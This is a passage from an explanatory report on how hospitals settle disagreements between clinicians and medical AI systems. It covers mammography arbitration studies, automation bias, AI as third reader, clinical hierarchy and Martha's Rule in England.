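The arbitrators were very good at telling the cancers that screening had originally found from false alarms. With cancers found later, they overruled the AI system about as often as they did with healthy women, so their judgement added almost nothing. This is partly because the later group included only cancers that the original readers or arbitrators had passed over. The new arbitrators had similar training and mostly passed over them too.

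Letting every AI recall stand would have meant recalling all 93 cancer cases in which the AI was overruled, but it would also have added 2,307 needless recalls, or about 25 for each cancer. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9.2%. The next screening round found 52 of the 93 cancers anyway, and nobody knows how much those women would have gained from an earlier diagnosis.

### Why the arbitrators overruled correct recalls

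Many of the 93 decisions were reasonable given what the arbitrators saw, although *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the research, describes them as mistakes. Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's location in 84 of the cases, and in 36 of those the AI system had not marked it correctly. An arbitrator who saw normal tissue inside the AI system's box and dismissed the recall had read that part of the image correctly. Recalling the woman might still have led someone to find the cancer by luck.

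In another 20 cases the system had marked the cancer but had also drawn boxes elsewhere, and in four it had marked one of the woman's cancers and missed another. Extra boxes may have made the correct one less convincing. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. In the remaining 24 cases the system had marked only the cancer, and these are the most likely to be errors by the arbitrators.

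A well-placed box does not prove that an abnormality was visible on the mammogram. For the later cancers, experts located the tumour on the scans that eventually revealed it, then marked the same place on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists reviewed interval cancers from a Swiss programme and found no abnormality on 68.9% of the earlier mammograms.

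*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of 46 interval cancers that followed screening with a three-dimensional form of mammography. Radiologists who knew the diagnosis judged that 41% had left no sign on the screening images, 42% had left minimal signs and 17% had been plainly missed. An AI system gave 37% of the cancers its highest risk score. Cancers that an AI system flags are probably more visible than average, so these reviews may overstate how many of the 93 were invisible.

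Earlier mammograms probably also led arbitrators to overrule the AI system in some cases. A spot that has not changed in three years is less likely to be cancer, and Google's system does not compare images over time. Of the 93 overruled cases, 75% had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI version. The arbitrators said the earlier image had changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cases that had one. But they said the same of 60% of all arbitrated cases with earlier images, so this influence was not specific to the errors. Comparing images presumably also helped them dismiss many of the 2,307 false alarms.

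Warren and colleagues also suggest that the readers could not see why the system recommended a recall. It marked findings with boxes but did not show whether a box contained a mass or calcifications (specks of calcium), or how suspicious the finding was. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the system's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrated cases in the AI version. This is weak evidence that the lack of explanation mattered, because people who have just overruled a system will naturally be dissatisfied with it. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the system, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcifications.

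Misplaced boxes are the best-supported explanation, since they directly account for about four in ten of the cases with a known location. The study cannot separate the other explanations. To do that, researchers would have to show only some arbitrators the reasons for a recall, or show only some the earlier images. Better reasons for a recall could help arbitrators recognise a faint but visible tumour when the box is in the right place, but not when it is in the wrong place, and they might make a false alarm more persuasive.

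### How much time the AI system saved

The AI system halved the number of first and second readings by humans, but the number of arbitrations rose by 53%. The increase depended heavily on each centre's rules for arbitration. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and its arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. The other already arbitrated every proposed recall, even when both readers agreed, and its arbitrations rose only from 2,558 to 3,125.

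The rise at the first centre may also reflect how little its human readers had disagreed before. Kelly and colleagues, who tested the same Google system in a companion study, report that second readers at both centres could see the first reader's opinion. The AI system formed its opinion without seeing the first reader's.

Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI version would cut total reading time by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Under the same assumption, their published counts give a saving of about 34%. If an arbitration took ten times as long as a single reading, which is plausible when two people discuss a case, the saving would be about 22%.

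Kelly and colleagues made the same assumption and found a saving of 32%. They simulated replacing the second reader with an AI system for 115,973 women at five British screening services, keeping two human readers for mammograms the system could not process. Readings before arbitration fell by 46%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitrations rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. At services that let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, the AI system would save radiographers' time but give the doctors who arbitrate more work.

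The companion study also shows why a simulation that stops before arbitration can be misleading. With the AI system as second reader, the pair flagged 17.7% more cancers than two human readers had. In the arbitration study, the gain was almost the same before arbitration, at 17.4%, but fell to 2.6% afterward.

Kelly and colleagues also ran the system on 9,266 current cases at 12 London screening sites. After two weeks they had to reset the threshold, and they chose the new one partly to keep the expected number of arbitrations below two and a half times the usual number. The system usually returned a result within 18 minutes of the scan, while the first human reading took about two days. Because the system ran silently, they could not test whether any arbitrator would follow it.

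Arbitration rules affect patients as well as workload. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7% after the AI system was introduced, while at the other centre the rate barely changed. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) found similar variation across six studies, with more recalls in some and fewer in others. It attributes the differences to the choice of threshold and the handling of disagreements rather than the algorithm.

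The British EDITH trial will compare several AI tools at 30 sites. Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist who worked on both Google studies, told Imperial College London's Dara O'Hare that the arbitration results would help determine how the trial handles mammograms that a human reads as normal but the AI system does not.

### Do readers judge an AI system more harshly than a colleague?

The London arbitrators always knew which opinion came from the AI system, so prejudice against it could explain some of their decisions. But the published figures imply that they also dismissed 24 of the roughly 36 cancers that only the human first reader had flagged in the AI version.

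In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system each served as first reader. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case with the first reader's boxes on the screen and made the final decision. For each second reader, the researchers chose at random whether a case came with a human's boxes or the AI system's, and whether to reveal which. Human and AI boxes looked the same.

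Final decisions were correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI system had read first and for 85.0% when a radiologist had. The gap arose mainly because the AI system was a worse first reader. When the researchers set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists.

The second readers corrected the AI system's errors more readily than their colleagues' errors. Among equally accurate first readings, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI system had read first. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as healthy scepticism. Alternatively, the AI system's errors may have been easier to spot. The second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms about large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. Radiologists acting as first readers would rarely flag an obviously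 harmless deposit, so their errors may be harder to correct.

Second readers corrected 19.1% of errors when they were told who had read first, compared with 13.6% when they were not. In their abstract, Sossavi and colleagues attribute the increase to learning that the first reader was an AI system, but the figures compare knowing the first reader's identity, whether human or AI, with not knowing it. They support telling arbitrators where an opinion came from, but they do not show that learning it came from an AI made readers more careful.

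The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI system had correctly flagged, and none that a radiologist had correctly flagged. Knowing whether the AI or a radiologist had flagged a cancer does not seem to explain this, because seven of the dismissals came when the readers knew and six when they did not. Most of these tumours were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. The boxes marking them may also have been too large or too small to draw the readers' attention.

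These results come from an artificial setting in which more than a third of the women had cancer and the second readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. After the researchers adjusted the results to a realistic cancer rate, the readers would still have recalled 17% to 21% of women, about four or five times the rate in the London study.

### If arbitrators trusted the AI system too much

The arbitrators in London mostly resisted the AI system, but others might develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Berger and colleagues' model of a tie-breaker who sometimes copies a colleague can also represent this bias.

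Applied to the London figures, the model predicts a fairly large number of needless recalls for each extra cancer detected. If the arbitrators had copied the AI system in a random quarter of cases, the programme would have recalled about 20 more women with cancer and about 420 more healthy women. If they had copied it every time, in effect letting it decide alone, sensitivity would have risen from 49.2% to 60.4% and specificity would have fallen from 96.8% to 93.0%. The programme would have recalled 81 more women with cancer and nearly 1,700 more healthy women, or about 21 needless recalls for each additional cancer.

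Even this makes automation bias look less harmful than it is, because it counts a recall as a success when the system has marked the wrong part of the breast. Arbitrators who copied the system would also dismiss a colleague's correct suspicion whenever the system flagged nothing. The arbitrators in the London study upheld about 12 such suspicions, half of them about cancers that screening had originally found.

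### AI as a third reader

A programme can also keep both radiologists and add the AI system as a third reader. If the system flags a woman whom both radiologists have cleared, her case goes to a consensus meeting or another radiologist. This adds human work, but the programme still finds everything the two radiologists would have found without the AI system.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested AI alongside two radiologists in screening 15,356 women at six German sites. The radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. They then met with a programme director to discuss every case that either radiologist or the AI had flagged, with the AI result available. The programme found 115 cancers, including 10 that only the AI had flagged, an increase of 9.5%. Adding the AI raised the number of cases discussed from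 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of recalls from 689 to 838, or about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls for each additional cancer.

Nine of the 10 additional cancers were invasive, all of a type that usually grows slowly, and some might never have harmed the women. The AI system missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that replacing one radiologist with the AI system would have found 110 or 111 cancers with 704 recalls, compared with 105 cancers and 689 recalls for two radiologists without AI. Most of the benefit therefore did not require a third reader, but the missed triple-negative cancers are a reason for caution about replacing a radiologist.

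An earlier programme in Hungary sent each case the AI system flagged to one additional radiologist. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes two pilots followed by live use. In the first pilot, one senior radiologist reviewed 396 flagged cases and recalled six women, all of whom had cancer. In live use, three radiologists shared 1,186 flagged cases and recalled 48 women, 11 of whom had cancer. In a simulation, a stricter threshold would have reduced the flagged cases to 457 and still found 10 of the 11 cancers.

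In Sweden, the ScreenTrustCAD trial sent mammograms flagged by AI to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports how often the discussion led to a recall, depending on who or what had flagged the woman. The next table compares what human judges did in the three countries when only the AI had flagged a woman.

| | Recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 AI flags |
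|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, live use, Ng and colleagues | 4.0% | 23% | 9 |
| Sweden, as reported by AuntMinnie | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Germany, Lehnen and colleagues | 17.3% | 6.7% | 12 |

The German meetings recalled about four times as many of the flagged women as the Hungarian radiologists did but found only slightly more cancers per flag. This may mean that strict judges can find most of the cancers that anyone would find from these flags, but the programmes used different AI systems, thresholds and populations.

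In the Swedish data, the consensus discussion recalled 14.2% of the women whom a single radiologist had flagged, three times the rate for women flagged only by the AI system. Yet only 3.4% of those recalled women had cancer, compared with 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag. Some of this gap is expected, because people who accept only the most striking AI flags will find cancer in a larger share of the women they recall. But AI flags also led to about twice as many detected cancers per flag, so the discussions probably gave them too little weight compared with a radiologist's flags.

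Unlike the London study, all three studies could count missed cancers as correct dismissals. This can happen when a meeting dismisses an AI flag and nobody follows the woman for several years. The German researchers had no data on interval or next-round cancers. At the time of AuntMinnie's report, the Swedish team was still waiting for enough follow-up to check whether its discussions had wrongly dismissed AI flags more often than radiologists' flags.

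### Urgent care, judged in hindsight

Many medical decisions cannot be checked against a later test, the way a mammogram can be checked against a biopsy. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, asked experts to judge 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, an American clinic that treats patients by video. Before each visit, an AI system from the company K Health questioned the patient by chat for about five minutes. It then used the answers and the medical record to suggest diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The physician could see these suggestions by scrolling down, but nobody recorded whether they did.

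The physician's decisions fully matched the AI system's recommendations in 262 visits and differed in at least one respect in 199. For all 199 and a sample of the others, two experienced physicians independently rated both the decisions and the recommendations as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If their ratings of either were more than one step apart on this four-point scale, a third physician joined them to discuss the case.

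| Across all 461 visits, after weighting | AI system | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Rated better than the other | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Rated optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Rated potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

In the remaining 67.9%, the experts rated the AI system and the physician equally. The AI system's advantage was largest for urinary symptoms, where the experts rated it better in 41% of cases and the physician better in 9%. For vaginal symptoms, the two were even.

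When the experts preferred the AI system, the physician had often skipped a useful test, prescribed antibiotics for a viral infection or failed to send the patient to be examined in person. They preferred the physician in some cases because the AI system had sent the patient to an emergency department unnecessarily. The AI system also could not adjust when a patient told the physician something that contradicted the chat, or when the video showed something the patient had not described.

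Unlike usual tie-breakers, these experts ruled in hindsight and changed nobody's treatment. They spent about 20 minutes on each case, working from transcripts, and could not question the patients. They knew which recommendation came from the AI system. The researchers did not follow the patients to find out who recovered. K Health paid for the study, and its employees carried out the adjudication.

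The rating scale may also have favoured the AI system. An optimal rating required management that followed clinical guidelines, and K Health had built rules from such guidelines into its system. On the other hand, the AI system had to decide before the video visit, while the physician decided with more information.

The physician Arman Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, adds that the study covered only simple complaints and left out 133 visits in which the AI system withheld its recommendations. The system does this when it cannot clearly determine whether a patient needs an emergency department, and a human tie-breaker might be most useful in those cases.

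The experts often disagreed with each other about the visits where the physician and the AI system had differed, which is perhaps the most useful result for anyone planning to appoint a tie-breaker. They needed a third physician in 114 of those 199 visits, but in only two of the 85 sampled visits where the physician and the AI system had matched. With a single expert as tie-breaker, the outcome of many disputes would have depended on which expert the clinic asked. Shahriar notes that the researchers did not publish how often the three agreed after their discussion, or whether the discussions tended to favor the AI system or the physician.

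## Who has the final word in medicine, and who can challenge it?

The experts who compared K Health's AI system with physicians worked from transcripts and could criticise a decision without facing the person who made it. Hospital disputes are more awkward because the clinician who settles one often ranks above or below the colleague she is judging, and may have to work with that colleague the next day. Rank can affect what she says and whether others listen to her.

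### The usual order of authority

Titles vary by country, but most hospitals have a similar chain of command. A trainee (a resident in North America) answers to a senior physician (an attending in the US, a consultant in the UK). The senior physician is usually the physician in charge and answers to a head of department. Nurses and pharmacists carry out or check doctors' orders but have their own licences, managers and professional duties. The table shows a typical division of powers, though local rules differ.

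| | Usually decides | Can refuse or stop | Can take a concern to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | Routine care, under supervision | An act they believe is unsafe or against the patient's wishes | The senior physician, then another senior or the head of department |
| Senior physician | The final diagnosis and treatment plan, with the patient's consent | A trainee's plan | A colleague or the head of department |
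| Head of department | Protocols, staffing and who covers which patients | A physician's involvement in a case, if there is a serious problem | The hospital's medical director |
| Nurse | Much of the bedside care, and when to call for help | An order they believe is unsafe | The physician, then a senior nurse or a more senior physician |
| Pharmacist | Whether a prescription is safe to dispense | Dispensing, until the prescriber answers a query | The prescriber, then the prescriber's senior |

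Nurses and pharmacists usually cannot choose a different treatment, but they can stop a dangerous one. A pharmacist who refuses to dispense ten times the normal dose prevents the harm without the authority to set the right dose. Refusing works less well when the danger is in doing nothing. A nurse who thinks a patient needs intensive care cannot get him there by refusing an order, so she has to persuade someone.

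The chain of command exists for good reasons. A team that debated every drug during a cardiac arrest could lose the patient. Patients also need to know who is responsible for their care, and trainees can safely make real decisions only if someone more experienced is supervising. Deferring to the senior physician is usually sensible because she is more likely to be right, but a junior who always defers can't catch her mistakes.

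Sometimes clinicians keep their doubts to themselves. *Speaking up* (Srivastava, 2013) describes two physicians who realised after a patient's death that both had doubted his fitness for surgery and neither had said so. In other cases, a junior doctor raises a concern and a senior dismisses it. *Axing the totem pole*, published by MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors in legal cases, describes a doctor who feared that a child with chickenpox was developing a life-threatening complication. A senior doctor told him to send the child home, and the child died that night. In another case, a junior doctor objected to injecting the cancer drug vincristine into an 18-year-old patient's spine but gave in under pressure from his senior, and the patient died. That junior had already objected and had the power to refuse, so encouraging him to speak up would not have been enough.

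Senior doctors may not notice that their colleagues are keeping quiet. PSNet, an American patient safety website, reports a survey by Sexton and colleagues in which nearly 80% of senior surgeons thought teamwork in the operating room was strong. Only 10% of anaesthesia residents agreed. A surgeon may believe that her team would tell her about a mistake because she doesn't know about the times they didn't.

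### When a senior gives a wrong order

Researchers can't give real patients wrong treatments to see who objects, so they use simulations. For *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (2013), Sydor, Bould, Naik and their colleagues recruited 49 anaesthesia residents at two Canadian universities, who believed they were taking part in a teamwork exercise. An actor played a new senior anaesthetist whom the residents could expect to work with soon. During the simulated crisis, the actor told each resident to give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused it.

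Most of the residents gave the blood. The researchers had randomly assigned them to teams whose other members, also actors, behaved either hierarchically or more equally, but the team's behavior made no difference to how strongly the residents challenged the order. Seniority did make a difference, as final-year residents typically challenged the order effectively, while second-year residents typically asked a single question or stated an objection and then dropped it.

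People may obey more readily when they know the patient isn't real, but most of the residents said in interviews afterwards that they would have done the same with a real patient. Some said they phrased objections as questions so the senior would not feel challenged.

*Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and Everett, 2015) also reports that a more inclusive senior made no significant difference to how likely residents were to speak up. In the simulated airway emergency, the senior anaesthetist made wrong decisions while following either a hierarchical or an inclusive script. An approachable boss may still help over months of working together, which a single simulation can't test.

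Teaching junior doctors specific ways to challenge a supervisor seems to work better than general teamwork training alone. In Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), *Challenging authority during an emergency*, residents who had learned these techniques did better in a simulated emergency than those who had received only the general training.

Without such training, people tend to hint at their concerns. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes 13 runs of a simulated birth in which the obstetrician made errors of judgement or behaved unprofessionally at five scripted moments. The lower-ranking staff relied mainly on indirect challenges. In *Facing hierarchy*, eight obstetrics residents encountered a supervisor whose decision endangered the mother and baby. Some only reported clinical information, while others presented it in a way they hoped would change the supervisor's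 mind.

Cancer staff interviewed for *Trade-offs between voice and silence* found it especially hard to point out an error in front of the patient, so they hinted at it with questions, gestures and other signals. A surgeon can act on a hint without losing face, and the patient stays calm, but the surgeon may miss the hint.

In most of these simulations, the senior was plainly wrong. A junior who disagrees with a senior about an AI system's output will often be much less sure that the senior is wrong. A plastic surgery consultant in *Understanding determinants of infection control practices in surgery* said that trainees with only weak evidence find it very hard to challenge a consultant, because they assume that the consultant knows more. An unexplained score of 71 from an AI system is weak evidence of this kind. Most residents gave in over a transfusion that the patient had refused, so few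 are likely to hold out over a faint shadow on a scan.

### Ways around rank

The two-challenge rule comes from aviation. In the version KevinMD (2013) describes, the pilot who is not flying asks whether the other pilot is aware of the aircraft's position. She asks again if there is no acknowledgement, and takes control if there is still none.

The hospital version is weaker. *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, a training exercise for anaesthesia residents, sets out the steps from TeamSTEPPS, an American programme for teaching teamwork. A team member states the concern, the problem and a proposed solution firmly and respectfully. If others ignore her, she repeats the concern and makes sure the person she is challenging acknowledges it. If that fails, she uses stronger phrases ("I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable", "This is a safety issue"), calls a supervisor or goes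 up the chain of command.

Unlike a second pilot, who can fly the plane, a nurse usually can't take over an operation, so the hospital rule secures an answer but leaves the decision with the same person. It also does little about a senior who listens, understands and is still wrong. For such cases, a chain-of-command policy tells staff whom to call, and in what order, if the physician does not resolve the concern. Because the policy requires the call, the nurse can present it as following procedure rather than as an attack on the physician. But the next person up may be a head of department who has never seen the patient and will probably hear the physician's account first.

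Pharmacists can object more easily. They routinely check prescriptions, so a query about a dose doesn't suggest that the prescriber is unusually careless. They also don't dispense the drug until the prescriber replies, so they can prevent harm without winning an argument.

A nurse with a deteriorating patient has the opposite problem, because waiting may kill him. Many hospitals have rapid response teams for this. A nurse can call the team without the treating physician's permission when the patient's measurements cross a set limit or when she is simply worried. The team, usually staff with intensive care experience, comes to the bedside and assesses the patient afresh.

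Hospitals can also set aside a moment for objections. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up in the operating room* evaluated structured briefings held during operations. Anaesthesia staff, scrub technicians and circulators (who fetch supplies and equipment) all found it easier to speak up after the briefings began. Residents had rated it easy from the start. The study compared people's own ratings before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. Anaesthesia staff and circulators found it harder to speak up during difficult operations, when an unnoticed mistake may do more damage.

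Junior staff already think it is proper to ask questions. In *The role of communication in the operating theatre*, about 91% of anaesthesia trainees disagreed that junior staff should not question their seniors' decisions. The Canadian residents who gave the blood might well have given the same answer beforehand.

### Martha's Rule

England has gone further by letting patients and families call for a review. Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after hospital staff failed to respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents blame hierarchy, poor communication and some doctors' resistance to being challenged, according to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026).

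Under Martha's Rule, staff ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. If a patient is deteriorating and the treating team isn't responding, the patient, a relative or a member of staff can call for an urgent review by a different team.

People made more than 19,000 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down the first 13,481.

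| Who called | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 (29%) |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 (20%) |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 (60%) |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 (32%) |

About 58% of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration changed the patient's care. Of the 4,336, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to other changes in treatment, such as scans, antibiotics or fluids. In the remaining 1,832, the reviewers gave advice but changed nothing. Many of the other 9,145 calls were also useful, including 3,340 about clinical concerns such as delayed tests or problems with medication.

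These are good results for a phone line, but they don't show how many patients it saved, because the ward team might have noticed the deterioration an hour later and done the same thing. The results also don't show how often the reviewing team disagreed with the treating team rather than reaching the same conclusion sooner.

The staff figures are harder to interpret. In March 2026, staff made 156 calls at the 216 hospital sites that reported data, fewer than one per site. The normal chain may deal with most concerns, but staff may also be reluctant to go over a colleague's head and call only when they are nearly certain. Such reluctance would help explain why 60% of their calls concern acute deterioration, but so would their clinical training, which helps them recognise it.

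The same data include calls made by people who disagreed with a reassuring score. Hospital staff calculate an early warning score from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and call for help if it passes a threshold, much as they might use a very simple decision support system. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of these (81%), the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 1,248 of those 1,816 calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

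This doesn't mean that the scores miss four in five deteriorating patients, because families have less reason to call when a score is high enough that staff should already be responding. NHS England warns against using the data to compare the two methods. Even so, the calls brought help to many patients whose scores would not have triggered it.

Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement would not have covered these patients, because the score and the treating team did not conflict. The score was reassuring and, at least in the caller's view, the team was not responding. A relative could challenge both at once by calling a different team. Such calls are a partial remedy for false confirmation, but they depend on someone noticing that the patient looks ill, so they would not help a relative catch a tumour missed on a scan.

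Access is also uneven. NHS England reports that an early evaluation of three hospitals found barriers for people who are isolated, have cognitive impairments or face language difficulties. These patients may be the least able to argue with a doctor.

The National Health Service plans to extend the rule to all emergency departments by March 2028. Healthcare Today reports that a pilot in seven hospital trusts produced 69 calls over about six months and needed no extra clinical staff.

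### Where an AI system fits in

An AI system has no rank, but a hospital can choose how much its output affects what happens next. If the system only gives advice, the physician can ignore it. If it raises an alarm, someone has to respond, though they may decide to do nothing further. If its recommendation is the default, staff carry it out unless someone with enough authority cancels it.

When nobody speaks up, the physician's plan goes ahead if the system is an adviser, but the system's plan goes ahead if its output is the default. Since juniors often stay silent even when they are sure something is wrong, the choice between these arrangements can matter as much as any formal statement about who has the final word.

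Clinicians can easily ignore an AI that only advises, which protects patients from its errors but wastes its correct advice. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that clinicians ignore 49% to 96% of medication alerts that interrupt their work. Many of those alerts are probably trivial, but a physician who has learned to dismiss them without reading them may dismiss an important one too.

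In 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, a system that estimates which emergency patients have sepsis or will soon develop it. Nurses from the rapid response team monitor the results and phone the emergency physician about patients at high risk. The physician then decides whether to treat.

A phone call is much harder to ignore than a pop-up, but it puts the nurse in an unusual position, since nurses do not normally ring emergency physicians to suggest a diagnosis. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied the programme in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), describe the tact nurses needed in judging when to call and how to put the news to a busy physician. The system may have made this easier, because a nurse could report a risk score without claiming to know better than the physician. But if the physician disagreed, the nurse had little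 to argue with, because the system did not explain its scores in a way she could pass on.

Stanford Hospital's deterioration alert goes to the nurse and physician simultaneously, and they are supposed to assess the patient's risk together. This makes it easier for the nurse to speak up, because the nurse doesn't have to start the conversation. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo et al., 2024) compared patients whose scores fell just above and just below the alert threshold. Emergencies and transfers to intensive care were about 10 percentage points less common among patients just above it, with a wide margin of error. The study can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of having the nurse and physician talk, and the conversation may account for much of the benefit.

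Disputes are sharper when staff must follow the system's output by default. In 2023, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California told The Wall Street Journal about a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She was sure it was wrong, because leukaemia can cause the same abnormal blood counts. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and she said she could face discipline if she overrode it and was mistaken. She followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood. The union National Nurses United argues that nurses should be free to override such alerts on their own judgement.

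A hospital may reasonably prefer many needless blood tests to one missed infection, because untreated sepsis can kill within hours and a blood test does little harm. A confident nurse may also be wrong. But the hospital's rule makes her justify her judgement to a senior while requiring no justification for the alert, and it puts her at personal risk only if she overrides the alert. She will therefore sometimes follow an alert that she knows is wrong, and the hospital will record this as agreement.

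A default is also harder to defend as the intervention becomes more dangerous. If Dr. Parker's patient were given the full dose of anticoagulants by default and a nurse had to wake a senior physician to stop it, the patient's safety might depend on whether the nurse was willing to do so.

### What clinicians say they want

Physicians generally want advice from AI systems but want to make the decision themselves. Grosser (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, reports interviews with seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI system for choosing antibiotics. All seven said that AI should not replace physicians as decision-makers. They differed on whether they would question their own competence if AI contradicted them. Some said they would not, because no AI system could match their experience and values. A few said they would,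 including one who would feel uncertain if the system gave a different diagnosis or treatment.

Van Cauwenberge and colleagues interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium about imaginary computer systems with different powers. Many wanted the final say, but for different reasons. One said, "I do not think the computer system should be allowed to block you." Another said physicians would be more willing to follow a system that gave more information, which suggests that some of the resistance is to unexplained orders rather than to orders from a machine.

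Some of the physicians wanted the system to be able to block people. One, who called overconfident doctors "cowboys", thought it could protect them from themselves. Another thought it was dangerous to let physicians close a warning without changing anything. These physicians may have been thinking more of their colleagues than of themselves.

The Ghent physicians also contrasted AI with a colleague who can discuss a case, as Kempt and Nagel do. One said that with the AI, "it ends with a suggestion". However, the interviews took place before today's language models existed.

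In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter, Habli and their colleagues (2025) studied how different roles for AI work in practice. British clinicians used mock AI tools, based on six designs, in simulated consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section. Some tools only presented information, while others recommended a treatment. The project also considered systems that deal with the patient directly and leave a clinician to approve or veto the decision later. Both the clinicians and the actors worried about what would happen if the clinician and the AI disagreed, and everyone expected the clinician to be liable. Lawton and colleagues conclude that clinicians need to keep their autonomy.

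They also point out that there are alternatives to the usual design, in which the system recommends a treatment and the clinician accepts or rejects it. A tool could instead show Dr. Parker her patient's bleeding history and the size of the clot without recommending a treatment. There would then be no disagreement for a tie-breaker to settle, but the hospital would lose any benefit the system's own judgement could bring.

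All three studies mainly asked doctors how much power doctors should keep, so the answers are unsurprising. The Ghent physicians had little experience with such systems, and the German interviews were a small pilot for a questionnaire. Nurses, who often have to act on alerts they cannot cancel, might give different answers.

An adviser can also gain authority without any change in the rules. One of the German physicians expected hospital managers and health insurers to press doctors to listen to AI because it could save money. If physicians have to explain to a manager every recommendation they reject but none that they accept, accepting starts to become the default.

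### Is a senior or junior tie-breaker still a peer?

A recently qualified doctor and the head of her department could count as epistemic peers in Kempt and Nagel's sense if they studied the case with equal care. They would probably fail Elga's stricter test, because most people would expect the head to be right more often, at least in the head's own specialty.

Elmore and colleagues' simulation with experienced pathologists showed that a tie-breaker does not have to be a peer to improve accuracy, and that a better judge is usually preferable. But those pathologists never met, whereas a trainee on a ward who hears that the head of department sides with the AI system will probably drop her objection, even if she has noticed something the head missed. The hospital gets a more expert decision but may lose the exchange of reasons that Kempt and Nagel value.

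A junior tie-breaker may be reluctant to contradict the senior physician whose diagnosis she is reviewing. Suppose an AI system and a senior physician disagree about whether a scan shows a clot, and each is equally likely to be right. A junior colleague's private judgement is correct 80% of the time. If she always says what she thinks, her support raises the chance that the senior physician is right from 50% to 80%, and her dissent lowers it to 20%.

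Now suppose that when she disagrees with the senior, she says so only half the time. She then voices agreement 90% of the time when the senior is right and 60% of the time when the senior is wrong. Her support now raises the chance that the senior is right only to 60%. Her dissent still lowers it to 20%, because she is four times as likely to voice dissent when the senior is wrong as when the senior is right. A hospital that uses junior tie-breakers should therefore take their objections seriously and be less reassured by their agreement.

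Choosing someone of equal rank reduces this problem but may not remove it. The plastic surgery consultant who described trainees' silence added that consultants also find it hard to challenge their peers. Two consultants in one department may share patients, rotas and a head of department, and may need each other's goodwill. Martha's Rule avoids some of this by calling in a different team. A reviewer from outside the department may know less about the specialty but risks less by saying that the physician in charge is wrong.

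## What do law, insurers and professional bodies require?

Few rules require a hospital to bring in an outside reviewer when a clinician and an AI system disagree. Laws and guidelines on medical AI usually call for "human oversight", which can mean that a human can override the system, that a human must review its output before anyone acts on it, or that a second, independent human must decide.

Rules on diagnosis and treatment mostly require only that a clinician can override an AI system or must review its output. A radiologist can override the system if she may dismiss its flags, even if she never looks at most of them. Review means she has to look at every flag. A tie-breaker is someone else who decides when she and the system disagree. Insurance rules go further, because a clinician often has to confirm a refusal of coverage and the patient can then appeal to someone else.

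### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

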